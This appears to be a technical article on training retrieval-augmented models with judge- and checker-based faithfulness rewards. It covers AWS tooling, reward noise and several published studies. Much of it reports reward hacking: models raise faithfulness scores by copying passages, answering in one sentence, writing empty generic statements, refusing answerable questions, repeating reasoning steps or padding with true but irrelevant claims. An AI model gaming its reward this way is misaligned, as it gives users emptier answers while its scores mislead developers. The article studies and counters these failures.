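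Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar service for Amazon's Nova models. Its guide *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* describes two ways to supply a reward. A developer can choose a judge model and give it instructions, or write a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand. AWS provides four ready-made judge templates. One is called "RAG faithfulness (Context-grounded Q&A)", and the others cover instruction following, summarization and reasoning. None is specifically for answer relevance, so a developer who wants both faithfulness and relevance scores may have to edit a template or write a function.

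A Lambda function must return one overall reward, though it can also report the separate scores behind it. Unlike OpenAI's Python graders, it can call outside services, including judge models, so it could in principle run the full RAGAS procedure and combine the results by any rule.

HKU SPACE's *Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge*, a Hong Kong college's repost of an AWS article from April 2026, describes a run of this kind. The policy was Nova 2 Lite, and its task was to write comments on legal contracts using a set of reference guidelines. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, gave each comment a score from 1 to 5 on each of three questions:

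- Does the comment quote the contract and raise a relevant problem with the quoted text?
- Do the reference guidelines justify the concern?
- Can the reader act on it?

The reward was the plain average of the three scores for each comment, averaged again over all the comments on a contract. The same question partly covers both grounding and relevance. After training, the model scored 4.33 out of 5, the highest of the five models compared, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5.

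This is weak evidence that the comments got better. The 4.33 is itself a judge's score, and AWS counted only the best comment each model wrote on each contract, which hides any increase in bad ones. AWS says performance "remained strong" under a modified judge prompt, but gives no figures and reports no ratings by lawyers.

### Cost, delay and noise

Judging is a large part of the expense. In the contract project, AWS needed 4 to 8 answers per training example. A full run at its published settings of 516 training steps and 64 samples per step would require at least 33,000 judgments, each covering a whole contract and its guidelines.

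The judging also has to be quick, because training can stall while it waits for scores. AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* recommends that a reward function finish within seconds, and sets a maximum of 15 minutes. The default limit for a Lambda function is 3 seconds, which AWS says is too short for a judge to respond. Developers therefore run many calls in parallel and need a quota large enough that requests aren't refused. In the contract run, AWS also let training continue on answers from a slightly older version of the policy, to avoid waiting for every score.

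When thousands of calls run at once, some fail, and the reward function still has to return a reward. AWS's published advice on what to return is inconsistent. The contract article recommends a neutral 0.5, while the sample code in HKU SPACE's *How to build effective reward functions with AWS Lambda for Amazon Nova*, another reposted AWS article, returns 0. OpenAI's judge graders also defaulted to 0 when the judge's output wasn't a number.

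GRPO trains on these placeholders as if they were real scores. Suppose the judge call for the full answer fails in the product-rule example. With a placeholder of 0, that answer's advantage drops from +1.01 to −0.78, so training discourages the best answer in the group. With 0.5, its advantage is still positive, at +0.56. But if the call for the refusal fails instead, a placeholder of 0.5 raises the refusal's advantage from −1.28 to about −0.13, which removes almost all of the penalty for refusing. A neutral placeholder would be the mean reward of the other answers in the group, which makes the unscored answer's advantage zero.

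Noise remains even when every call succeeds, because a judge can score the same answer differently from one call to the next. AWS suggests measuring this by scoring the same samples several times. It also recommends setting the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0. This setting makes the scores more repeatable but not more accurate, since a judge can repeat the same mistake.

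Small groups make noise worse. AWS's sample configuration for GRPO generates only two answers per prompt. Under the standard formula, two unequal rewards always produce advantages of +1 and −1, however small the difference between them. AWS used 8 answers per prompt in the contract run, which reduces the problem.

Sources disagree somewhat about how finely a judge should score. The contract article recommends pass/fail verdicts because they vary less than scores on a 10-point scale, although its own judge used a five-point scale. OpenAI recommended "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", so that small improvements earn some reward. The RAGAS faithfulness score partly satisfies both recommendations because it averages pass/fail verdicts on individual statements, but only when an answer contains enough of them.

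AWS advises developers to check before training that the judge agrees with people at least as often as people agree with each other. This is a sensible minimum, but it tests the judge only on answers from before training.

### Two designs that worked

The strongest evidence for these rewards comes from projects that also measured something other than the reward. In both projects described here, a large judge model labeled the data and a smaller model learned to imitate the judge, so scoring took less compute.

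Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied search agents, which are models that alternate between reasoning, querying a search engine and reading the results. They started with Search-R1, an agent trained only on whether its final answer exactly matched the correct one. It often got the right answer without using what it had found. Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, only 61% of its reasoning steps were faithful to the search results they followed. A version with an extra reward for correct formatting was slightly more accurate, but only 36% of its reasoning steps were faithful, and it often moved on to the next query without discussing the documents.

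Their method, VERITAS, adds faithfulness to the reward. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether a reasoning step used the retrieved information properly in each of 27,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on most of these labels, because calling Claude during training would have been too slow and expensive. The smaller model's judgments matched Claude's on 90% of the examples kept for testing. They also matched one researcher's judgments on 91 of 100 examples, while Claude's matched on 85.

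The full reward is a weighted sum with very unequal weights:

*R* = 1.0 × (answer is correct) + 0.05 × (reasoning follows the search results) + 0.02 × (answer follows from the reasoning)

A favorable faithfulness verdict thus adds a twentieth as much reward as a correct answer, so a policy can't increase its reward by giving up correctness for it. The best version dropped the last term. The table compares that version with Search-R1 and with a run that included the faithfulness reward from the first step.

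| Training | Accuracy | Faithfulness to search results |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, correctness only | 0.431 | 0.608 |
| VERITAS, faithfulness reward from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 |
| VERITAS, faithfulness reward phased in later | 0.447 | 0.697 |

In the last row, the agent trained for one pass through the data on correctness alone, and the faithfulness weight then rose gradually over the next half pass. Zhou and colleagues call the middle row's run reward hacking because it gained more faithfulness but ended with lower accuracy than the phased version. It probably doesn't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition, because accuracy ended no lower than Search-R1's, although the reward kept the agent from an improvement it could have made. Performance also fell when Zhou and colleagues raised the faithfulness weights above 0.05.

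The faithfulness figures should carry less weight than the accuracy ones, because Zhou and colleagues computed them with the same small model that supplied the reward. A policy that had only learned to score well with that model would also show a large faithfulness gain. Accuracy, which doesn't depend on that model, rose by 1.6 percentage points, and three repeat runs of VERITAS scored between 0.442 and 0.446, so the gain is small but probably real.

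VERITAS had a known correct answer for every training question, which most RAG developers lack. Zhou and colleagues also used an older training method, proximal policy optimization, which doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation. Under GRPO, which does, the small weight on faithfulness would protect less. If the answers in a group were all correct or all wrong, only faithfulness would distinguish them, and the division would cancel out its small weight.

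Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Reward*, had no correct answers to rely on, so their reward came entirely from judgments of quality. They took pairs of answers from 12 language models on three tasks: answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarizing news articles. OpenAI's o3-mini compared each pair on four criteria:

- hallucination
- comprehensiveness, meaning how fully the answer uses the source and covers the request
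- verbosity
- attribution to the source, which applied only to the questions about web pages

The judge then chose an overall winner, with instructions to give the most weight to hallucination and comprehensiveness. It combined the criteria itself, without a formula. This design covers completeness, which the RAGAS formulas leave out, but nobody can tell exactly how the judge trades one criterion against another.

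People agreed with o3-mini's choice on 81% of 300 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also report that o3-mini upheld 97% of its own verdicts when asked to reconsider them. They showed it the earlier verdict each time, so the 97% is a poor measure of noise in its verdicts.

They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on 35,000 of these pairs. On new pairs, it matched o3-mini's judgments 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the best existing reward model they tested. Part of that lead must come from learning o3-mini's particular preferences, but Coman and colleagues also found that general reward models do poorly on answers based on retrieved passages.

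Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with RAFT, a simpler procedure than GRPO. The policy generates 16 answers to each prompt, the reward model selects the best one, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate it. After one round, they compared the new answers with those from before training. For a policy based on Mistral 7B, the new answer won 69.2% of comparisons according to the reward model, 68.4% according to o3-mini and 66% according to people.

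The human figure wasn't well below the other two, which suggests that the policy wasn't exploiting the reward model. But the human test had only 50 pairs per task. On questions about web pages, the task closest to ordinary RAG, people preferred the new answer in 31 of 50 cases, which could be chance. One round of choosing the best of 16 also puts much less pressure on a reward model than a long reinforcement learning run. *RAG-Reward* therefore shows that a judge's preferences can improve answers at first, as Gao and colleagues' curves predict, but not how much a developer can optimize for them before the gains reverse.

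### RAGAS itself as a reward

As of December 2026, no published training run appears to use the Ragas package itself as the reward. Researchers use it to check models trained in other ways. For example, *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about AI policy using pairs of better and worse answers, and used RAGAS faithfulness only to test the model afterwards on 208 questions. Companies may have used Ragas as a reward privately, and AWS's faithfulness template makes something similar easy to set up.

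Cost is one likely reason for the gap, and the closest published experiments use a checker instead. Pham and colleagues, for instance, used GRPO to train policies on the share of an answer's sentences that a checker considered supported. They then switched to a reward that gives each sentence its own advantage. The first reward has the same form as RAGAS faithfulness, but it counts sentences instead of statements and has no term for relevance.

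## What does a model learn when only faithfulness is rewarded?

When Pham and colleagues made the share of supported sentences the only reward, the scores rose under every training method they tried. But the models mostly raised their scores by copying from the passages, writing less, writing sentences with almost no content, or declining to answer.

### The setup

The reward came from the checker Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. A sentence counted as supported if the checker put the probability of support at 50% or more. Pham and colleagues trained four models, two from the Qwen3.5 family (9 and 4 billion parameters) and two from the Llama 3 family (8 and 3 billion). They trained the models on 3,689 questions from two collections, ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested them on other questions from both and on three collections not used in training (ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA),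 for a total of 20 combinations of model and test set.

The prompt told the models to answer "in your own words", use only the passages, say so if the passages didn't contain the answer, and leave out citation markers. Copying therefore went against the instructions, but the reward didn't depend on following them.

Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall within runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. They call any other sentence authored. An authored sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it when given the question instead of the passages. For example, "The song was released" is a vacuous reply to a question about a song. A grounded sentence is an authored sentence that says more than the question does and that the passages support.

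### Why copying raises the score

Let ρ be the fraction of an answer's sentences that are copied. Let *s*_c be the share of the copied sentences that the checker accepts, and *s*_a the share of the authored ones. The copied sentences contribute ρ*s*_c to the reward and the authored ones contribute (1 − ρ)*s*_a. Adding the two and rearranging gives

*R* = *s*_a + ρ(*s*_c − *s*_a)

As the copied share of an answer grows, the reward moves linearly from the support rate of the model's own sentences, *s*_a, to that of copied sentences, *s*_c. Before training, the checker rejected 15.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences on ASQA and 4.2% of its copied ones, so *s*_a was 0.847 and *s*_c was 0.958. At those rates, an answer scores 0.89 on average when 40% of it is copied, 0.94 when 80% is copied, and 0.96 when all of it is copied. The score rises because copied sentences replace the model's own, which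 are no more reliable than before.

GRPO magnifies small differences like these within a group of answers. The gap is wider on harder questions. On ELI5, which asks for long explanations, the checker rejected 23.9% of the same model's authored sentences and 3.0% of its copied ones. Even without training, choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers increased the amount of copied text for every model and test set that Pham and colleagues tried this on.

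A better checker wouldn't remove the incentive to copy, because RAGTruth's human annotators also found fewer errors in copied sentences. By their labels, the gap would be about 0.10, close to the checker's gap on ASQA. The error rate they found fell steadily as sentences copied more from the source, from 13.7% for the tenth of sentences with the least copied text to 0.6% for the tenth with the most.

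The checker may also be biased toward wording that resembles the passage. Pham and colleagues sorted authored sentences by how closely they resembled a passage sentence, and the checker accepted 91.4% of the most similar third and 74.8% of the least similar third. This gap could reflect the checker's bias, or models could make fewer mistakes when they stay close to the source, and the figures can't distinguish between the two.

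The formula holds for any score that averages verdicts over the parts of an answer, including RAGAS faithfulness if ρ counts statements instead of sentences. The size of the gap would depend on the judge.

### What the models learned

The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on ASQA, a dataset of short, ambiguous questions that each have several correct short answers. Exact match is the share of those short answers that appear in the model's response. The vacuous column gives the share of supported authored sentences that the checker would also accept given only the question. All figures except the word counts are percentages.

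| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

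Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no authored sentence. The answers averaged 14 words, so most of them can't have been much more than one short sentence from a passage. Shortening helps because leaving out an unsupported sentence raises the score, so a model that has trouble supporting its fourth sentence scores higher by stopping after the third. The answers shrank within the first quarter of training, and copied text passed 70% around the halfway point.

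Llama-3.1-8B, trained the same way, learned to write generic statements instead, most often "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward reached 99.8%, while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. The checker scored these sentences correctly, since a passage about a film does support the statement that a film was made. Copied text fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a developer watching only for copying would have thought training was going well.

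The KL penalty limits how far a model moves from its starting point, but it doesn't change which behavior earns more reward. It kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying at its original level, but the model's answers became shorter and emptier, and its refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%. Qwen3.5-4B's refusals rose much more on ELI5, from 7% to 76%. The two Llama models hardly refused more often, but they copied more than before on all five test sets.

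Pham and colleagues tried to reduce copying more directly with the copy penalty. They subtracted a multiple of the copied share of the text from the reward, and set the multiple equal to the gap *s*_c − *s*_a in the model's own answers to the training questions, which was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B. By the formula above, a copied sentence should then earn no more reward than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Refusals contain no copied text, and the checker must have accepted most of them, because the average faithfulness score was still 92%. RAGAS might score these answers differently, since its score for a bare refusal can depend on the software's default.

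Some of the extra refusals were right, though. A judge found the answer in the passages for only 248 of the 1,000 ELI5 questions, so a model that follows its prompt ought to refuse fairly often. When models trained with the KL penalty refused, 79% of their refusals were on questions the passages didn't answer, not far below the 85% for the untrained models. It seems wrong to count all of these as gaming. The copy penalty is harder to defend, since 47% of the refusals it produced were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

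Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives similar results. It trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred answer was the one with the higher faithfulness score, and copying rose from 38.8% to 53.4%. When Pham and colleagues used only pairs whose two answers contained almost the same amount of copied text, copying still rose, to 44.9%. So the problem isn't specific to GRPO, and balancing the training pairs alone doesn't remove it.

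### Whole answers and single sentences

GRPO adds a weakness of its own by giving every token in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues give the example of a group of two answers. The first has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and scores 1. The second has two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence, and scores 2/3. The advantages are +1 and −1, so the update makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two supported sentences less likely. Without its unsupported sentence, the second answer would also have scored 1, and its supported sentences would not have been penalized.

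They then counted how often this happens in answers from the untrained models. In many groups, an answer's score equals the average, so GRPO doesn't change the probability of its sentences. Among the sentences GRPO does affect, the share it made more likely was 72.0% for copied sentences, 75.5% for grounded ones, 58.8% for vacuous ones and 20.7% for unsupported authored ones. GRPO can therefore discourage unsupported claims, as intended, but it hardly distinguishes between quoting a passage and explaining it correctly.

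### Paying only for the model's own sentences

The remedy, which Pham and colleagues call Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the comparison. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- It is authored, by the five-word rule.
- It says more than the question, meaning that the checker doesn't accept it from the question alone.
- The checker accepts it from the passages.

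A sentence that fails any test earns 0. One that passes all three earns an amount that depends on the checker's confidence. If *p* is the probability of support, and the threshold is 0.5 as in these experiments, the credit is

*r* = max(0, 1 + log₂ *p*)

The reward is 0 at the threshold and 1 when the checker's probability is 1. A probability of 0.6 gives a reward of 0.26 and 0.9 gives 0.85, so the model gets more reward for sentences with a high probability than for ones that barely pass.

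ASC then pools the sentences from all the answers to a question and gives sentence *s* the advantage

*a*ₛ = (*r*ₛ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the credits in the pool. Every token in the sentence receives this advantage. In the example with two answers, suppose the checker is certain about each of the four grounded sentences. They earn 1 each, while the copied sentence and the unsupported one earn 0. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.47, so all four grounded sentences get +0.71, whichever answer they came from, and the other two get −1.41.

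Copied, vacuous and unsupported sentences earn no credit, and credits are never negative. So if any sentence in the pool earns credit, all of these sentences fall below the average and get a negative advantage. The method requires one more checker call for each authored sentence. It has no penalty weight to tune, though its tests do need thresholds.

### How well it works

The next table gives averages over the five test sets for Qwen3.5-9B. A separate judge, Gemma-4-31B, decided which authored sentences were errors, and a checker not used in training counted the supported ones. The sentence reward in the fourth row compares sentences with sentences, as ASC does, but gives credit for any supported sentence. The last four rows include the KL penalty.

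| Training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied text | Words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 97 | 5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 83 | 23% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 29 | 80% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 92 | 12% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 109 | 0.2% |

The copy penalty did by far the best on errors, but the few sentences it left were mostly refusals. Across all 20 combinations, ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38%, modestly better than the 31% to 36% of the other methods. ASC stands out because its answers also contained a median of 46% more supported authored sentences, and because copying, vacuous sentences and refusals all fell in every combination.

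Comparing sentences instead of whole answers didn't stop copying by itself. With the sentence reward, Qwen3.5-9B copied slightly more than before, and removing only the copy test from ASC had a similar effect. When Pham and colleagues kept all three tests but used whole-answer advantages, copying stayed below its original level, though the error rate rose on four of the five test sets. Which sentences are rewarded therefore seems to affect copying more than whether the advantages compare sentences or whole answers.

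Two human annotators checked the result without relying on any model. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they labeled one random authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one from the version trained with ASC, without knowing which was which. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the trained model's, a reduction of a quarter (*p* = 0.01). Gemma's verdicts for the same model and test set implied a larger reduction of 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%. Automatic evaluators may therefore overstate the gain somewhat, even when they played no part in training.

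ASC hardly improved the answers as a whole. Its answers won 51% of comparisons with the original model's answers under one judge model and 49% under another, counting ties as half. The human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, with the rest tied, a margin that could be chance. Answers from the model trained on the plain faithfulness reward with a KL penalty won about 43% of the time against the original model's under both judges. So ASC avoids the damage that the other rewards did, but readers may not notice much benefit.

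The copy test matches strings, so a model could get a copied sentence counted as authored by changing one word in every five. Pham and colleagues looked for this and didn't find it. The share of authored sentences that were just below the copying threshold fell from 11.3% before training to 9.2% after, and close paraphrases became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. But each run made only one pass over the training questions, and a longer run would give a model more chance to learn to do this.

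Models trained with ASC also refuse too rarely. A refusal normally earns no reward, so training discourages it even when it is the right response. On ELI5, where the passages usually lacked the answer, Qwen3.5-9B refused 0.3% of the time after training. On questions that the original models had rightly declined, the judge preferred the ASC-trained model's answer in only 32% of comparisons. A developer whose retriever often fails would need a separate reward for justified refusals.

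Finally, none of the three tests measures whether a sentence is relevant. In one published example, the question is what the tax rate on lottery winnings is in California. The ASC-trained model answers correctly, then adds a sentence about how the lottery spreads jackpot payments over 30 years, which passes all three tests. In another example, the question is what kind of series *Game of Thrones* is, and the answer also mentions that the television version won praise for its production values. Some of the 46% increase in supported sentences probably comes from sentences like these.

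### Correct steps that add nothing

Padding became a clearer problem in a study of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained three small reasoning models with between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They used HHEM-2.1, the small checker from Vectara, to score each sentence of the reasoning against the passages. A sentence received +1 if it was supported and the final answer was right, and −1 otherwise. Like Pham and colleagues' reward, this one rewarded support sentence by sentence, but in the reasoning rather than in the answer the user sees.

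During training, the models began to write reasoning steps that were correct but added no new information. In the published example, the question is whether the director of *Wild City* or *Codine* was born earlier. The reasoning correctly names Ringo Lam and Henri Colpi, then repeatedly restates who directed which film, adding each time that this "aligns with" the information provided. It gives Lam's date of birth, in 1955, but presents Colpi's, in 1921, as the start of a career. It never compares the two dates, which is all the question required.

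Requiring a correct final answer didn't prevent this repetition. Once the answer is right, the model still earns a reward for each supported sentence, and repeating an earlier one is the easiest way to add another.

Nie and colleagues responded with an information-gain penalty. For each sentence, an embedding model finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the checker accepts the new sentence, the penalty subtracts 0.2 for each time the reasoning has returned to that earlier sentence. The reward for such a sentence can't fall below zero. Counting all similar earlier sentences was simpler, but it penalized long reasoning too heavily, because related but useful steps also resemble one another.

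The penalty applied 10% to 16% of the time, depending on the model, and most often for the one based on DeepSeek-R1. Removing it lowered that model's average accuracy, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, only slightly, from 62.3 to 61.1. Removing a cruder penalty on repeated word sequences lowered accuracy to 54.7, so literal repetition was the bigger problem.

ASC has no equivalent of either penalty. Its second test compares a sentence with the question, not with the rest of the answer, so a grounded sentence that rephrases the previous one earns full credit. Qwen3.5-9B's answers grew only from 97 words to 109 in one pass through the data, so the model probably didn't learn to repeat itself much.

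### The case for copying

Some users would rather have the source's own words. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, asked people to check cited answers to 480 questions, including web searches and requests for medical advice. The answers ranged from strings of direct quotations to free rewriting. People verified quoted sentences fastest. Paraphrasing the quotations increased the time by more than 40%, and sentences from the freest answers took up to three times as long as quoted ones.

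But the same people found quoted answers less useful. For a question about whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer gave four quotations, from which the reader could work out that one director was Argentine and the other British. A rewritten answer began with "No". Quotations can't supply a conclusion that none of the sources states. Worledge and colleagues therefore suggest staying close to the sources where stakes are high and people often check, and allowing more rewriting elsewhere.

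Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, go further and train models to copy more. They had looked at six models whose answers people had annotated for RAGTruth, and noticed that those that copied more hallucinated less. They prompted a model to build answers largely from passage sentences, filtered the results for support, relevance and fluency, and used DPO to make such answers more likely than ordinary ones. They needed only 365 questions with their passages.

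On FaithEval, which tests whether a model follows a passage that contradicts common knowledge, the trained models beat the best alternatives by 12 to 25 percentage points, with Llama-3-8B reaching 92.8%. Part of this lead may come from the training data, which included 241 FaithEval questions. Long and colleagues excluded those questions from the test, but the competing methods had not trained on similar ones. Llama-3-8B also led on the simplest part of ConFiQA, another test with altered facts, which it had not trained on. It scored 83.6%, compared with 74.4% for the best other method that had not trained on ConFiQA.

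It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from copying. When the correct answer was known, Long and colleagues added it to the best copied response and added wrong answers to the others, so DPO also taught the models which conclusions to draw. The filters for relevance and fluency matter too, because they exclude the kind of short, useless copying that Qwen3.5-9B learned under plain GRPO. A model succeeds on FaithEval by repeating a passage even when it is false, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to copy may reproduce errors and biases in its sources.

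A compromise is to let the model write its own answer and attach a quotation to each claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on this task with 222 synthetic medical questions and four clinical guidelines as sources. Software can check whether a quotation appears in the source, and most models did well on this check. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims. But according to a judge that agreed closely with human annotators, the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. In one case the model advised starting low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation recommended aspirin without saying when to start. The missing evidence was usually elsewhere in the guideline sections that the model had read. The best model on this measure, GPT-5 mini, fully supported 78.3% of its claims. None of these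 models was trained with a reward for exact quotations, but the results suggest that such a reward, used alone, would again encourage only the easy part of the task.

Pham and colleagues' results cast doubt on their claim that plain faithfulness rewards already produce the verbatim quotation that some applications prefer. They concede that their remedy is the wrong choice for those applications. Qwen3.5-9B copied sentences without quotation marks or named sources, whereas the quotations that people found easy to check in 2024 had both. The reward also didn't depend on copying the right sentence, and the model's answers contained far fewer of the correct short answers after training. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same reward, almost stopped quoting.

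## Does adding relevance and detail to the reward help?

A model can raise its faithfulness score by writing less, so a natural response is to reward detail and relevance as well. Chen and colleagues tried this for long factual answers, with separate reward terms for accuracy, detail and relevance. In their tests, the relevance term undid the harm from rewarding accuracy alone, while the detail term mostly made things worse. Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce the method in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) and found no measurable benefit from the relevance term.

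### One term for each shortcut

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Its prompt contained no passages, so it had to answer from memory and couldn't raise its score by copying. The scorer was VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024). Like RAGAS faithfulness, it measures the share of an answer's claims that a model labels as supported, but it extracts only verifiable claims and searches the web for evidence for each.

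VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the extractions, searches and verdicts in parallel on 32 GPUs. They first fine-tuned the policy on 3,000 questions, using the most accurate of ten sampled answers to each, so that it learned to reason before answering. They then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more questions, sampling four answers to each.

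An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. Any other answer gets

*R* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*W*

where *F* is here the number of supported claims, *T* is the total number of claims, and *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

The first term rewards accuracy. Adding 1 to *T* prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that it also favors the longer of two equally accurate answers. An answer with a single correct claim earns 0.5, while one with 50 correct claims earns 0.98. RAGAS faithfulness would be 1 for both.

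Rewarding accuracy alone tends to shorten answers, because a model can get one fact right much more easily than 50. The second term is meant to counter this by rewarding additional claims, with a logarithm that makes each claim worth less than the one before.

A model rewarded for both accuracy and detail can still take a shortcut by adding correct but irrelevant facts, as Chen and colleagues found in early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", their model answered that he is an immigration attorney and said that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law, so almost none of the answer was about Wildes.

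The third term is supposed to penalize answers like this. The starting model acts as the judge and is prompted to write its own answer, then pick the better of the two without checking facts or favoring the longer one. The term therefore measures overall quality relative to the starting model, and relevance is only one part of that. RAGAS, by contrast, measures relevance by comparing embeddings.

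### What each term changed

Chen and colleagues trained the model with five settings of the weights. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. Accuracy is the share of claims that VeriScore found support for, and the next two columns give the number of claims per answer. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

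| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Accuracy | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
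| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone raised accuracy by 24.7 points, and the answers also gained supported claims. With a plain faithfulness reward, Pham and colleagues instead saw answers shrink to a sentence. The extra 1 in the denominator may partly explain the difference, since it penalizes very short answers. But GPT-4o preferred the new answers only 43.5% of the time.

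Adding the detail term produced the most accurate model of the five, with more supported claims than before, but also the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found more general statements in its answers that were true but less pertinent to the question. General statements are safer than specific ones. "Immigration lawyers represent clients in court" is almost certain to be supported, while the date of a particular case might not be. The detail term was meant to counteract the caution that comes from rewarding accuracy, but a model can raise both terms by writing more of these safe, general statements.

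The size of that drop is still surprising, because the detail term is tiny at λ = 0.01. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more supported claim adds 0.0064 to the accuracy term and only 0.0003 to the detail term, so the detail term increases the incentive to add claims by about 5%. The table has only one result per setting, so some of the difference between 43.5% and 36.9% could be chance. At λ = 0.1, the detail term adds half as much as the accuracy term, and its effect is easier to see. Answers had about 15 more supported claims than without the detail term, but also about six more unsupported ones, and the win rate fell below 50% even with the relevance term.

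The relevance term worked best without the detail term. Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by about 11 points. Accuracy was still 23.1 points higher than the starting model's. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model, so the final reward has no detail term (λ = 0). They also consider λ = 0.01 reasonable for developers who want more detail and don't mind some extra related information.

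The 8-billion-parameter starting model judged answers during training, while GPT-4o judged the results with a different prompt. VeriScore also used different models for training and testing. This makes it less likely that the policy had only learned the quirks of one judge. No people rated the answers, because checking long answers by hand was too expensive.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a separate team (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) saw the same problem when they trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward, apparently without a relevance term. The share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to everyday requests, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. They describe two shortcuts: adding correct but irrelevant information, and making high-level statements that are trivially true.

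### Why filler raises the reward

Amatya and colleagues use "filler claims" to mean true claims that don't address the question. An example with invented numbers shows how they raise the reward. Suppose an answer about Leon Wildes makes six claims about him, and VeriScore finds support for three. The accuracy term is 3/7, or 0.43. The policy then adds that immigration lawyers help people apply for visas. A web search easily confirms this, so the accuracy term rises to 4/8, or 0.50. One extra sentence is unlikely to change a judge's opinion of the whole answer, so the relevance term stays the same and the reward goes up by 0.07.

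The same calculation works for a claim that might be wrong. If VeriScore accepts a new claim with probability *p*, the expected accuracy term becomes (*F* + *p*)/(*T* + 2). This is higher than before whenever

*p* > *F*/(*T* + 1)

So adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of passing is higher than the answer's current score. In the Wildes example, the claim needs a better than 43% chance. The incentive to change the subject is strongest on questions the model knows little about, because its claims about the real subject often fail while general claims nearly always pass. The rule for RAGAS faithfulness is almost identical, with *F*/*T* on the right-hand side, but the filler would have to come from the retrieved passages.

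The relevance term limits this, because an answer with enough filler will lose the comparison and so lose μ, which is 0.1 in the main model. The protection varies a lot between answers. The last column of this table gives the number of filler claims that would add more than 0.1 to the reward, so that the policy gains even if the answer loses the comparison.

| Answer | Supported claims | Accuracy term | Gain from one filler claim | Filler claims worth more than μ |
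|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, half wrong | 3 of 6 | 0.43 | 0.071 | 2 |
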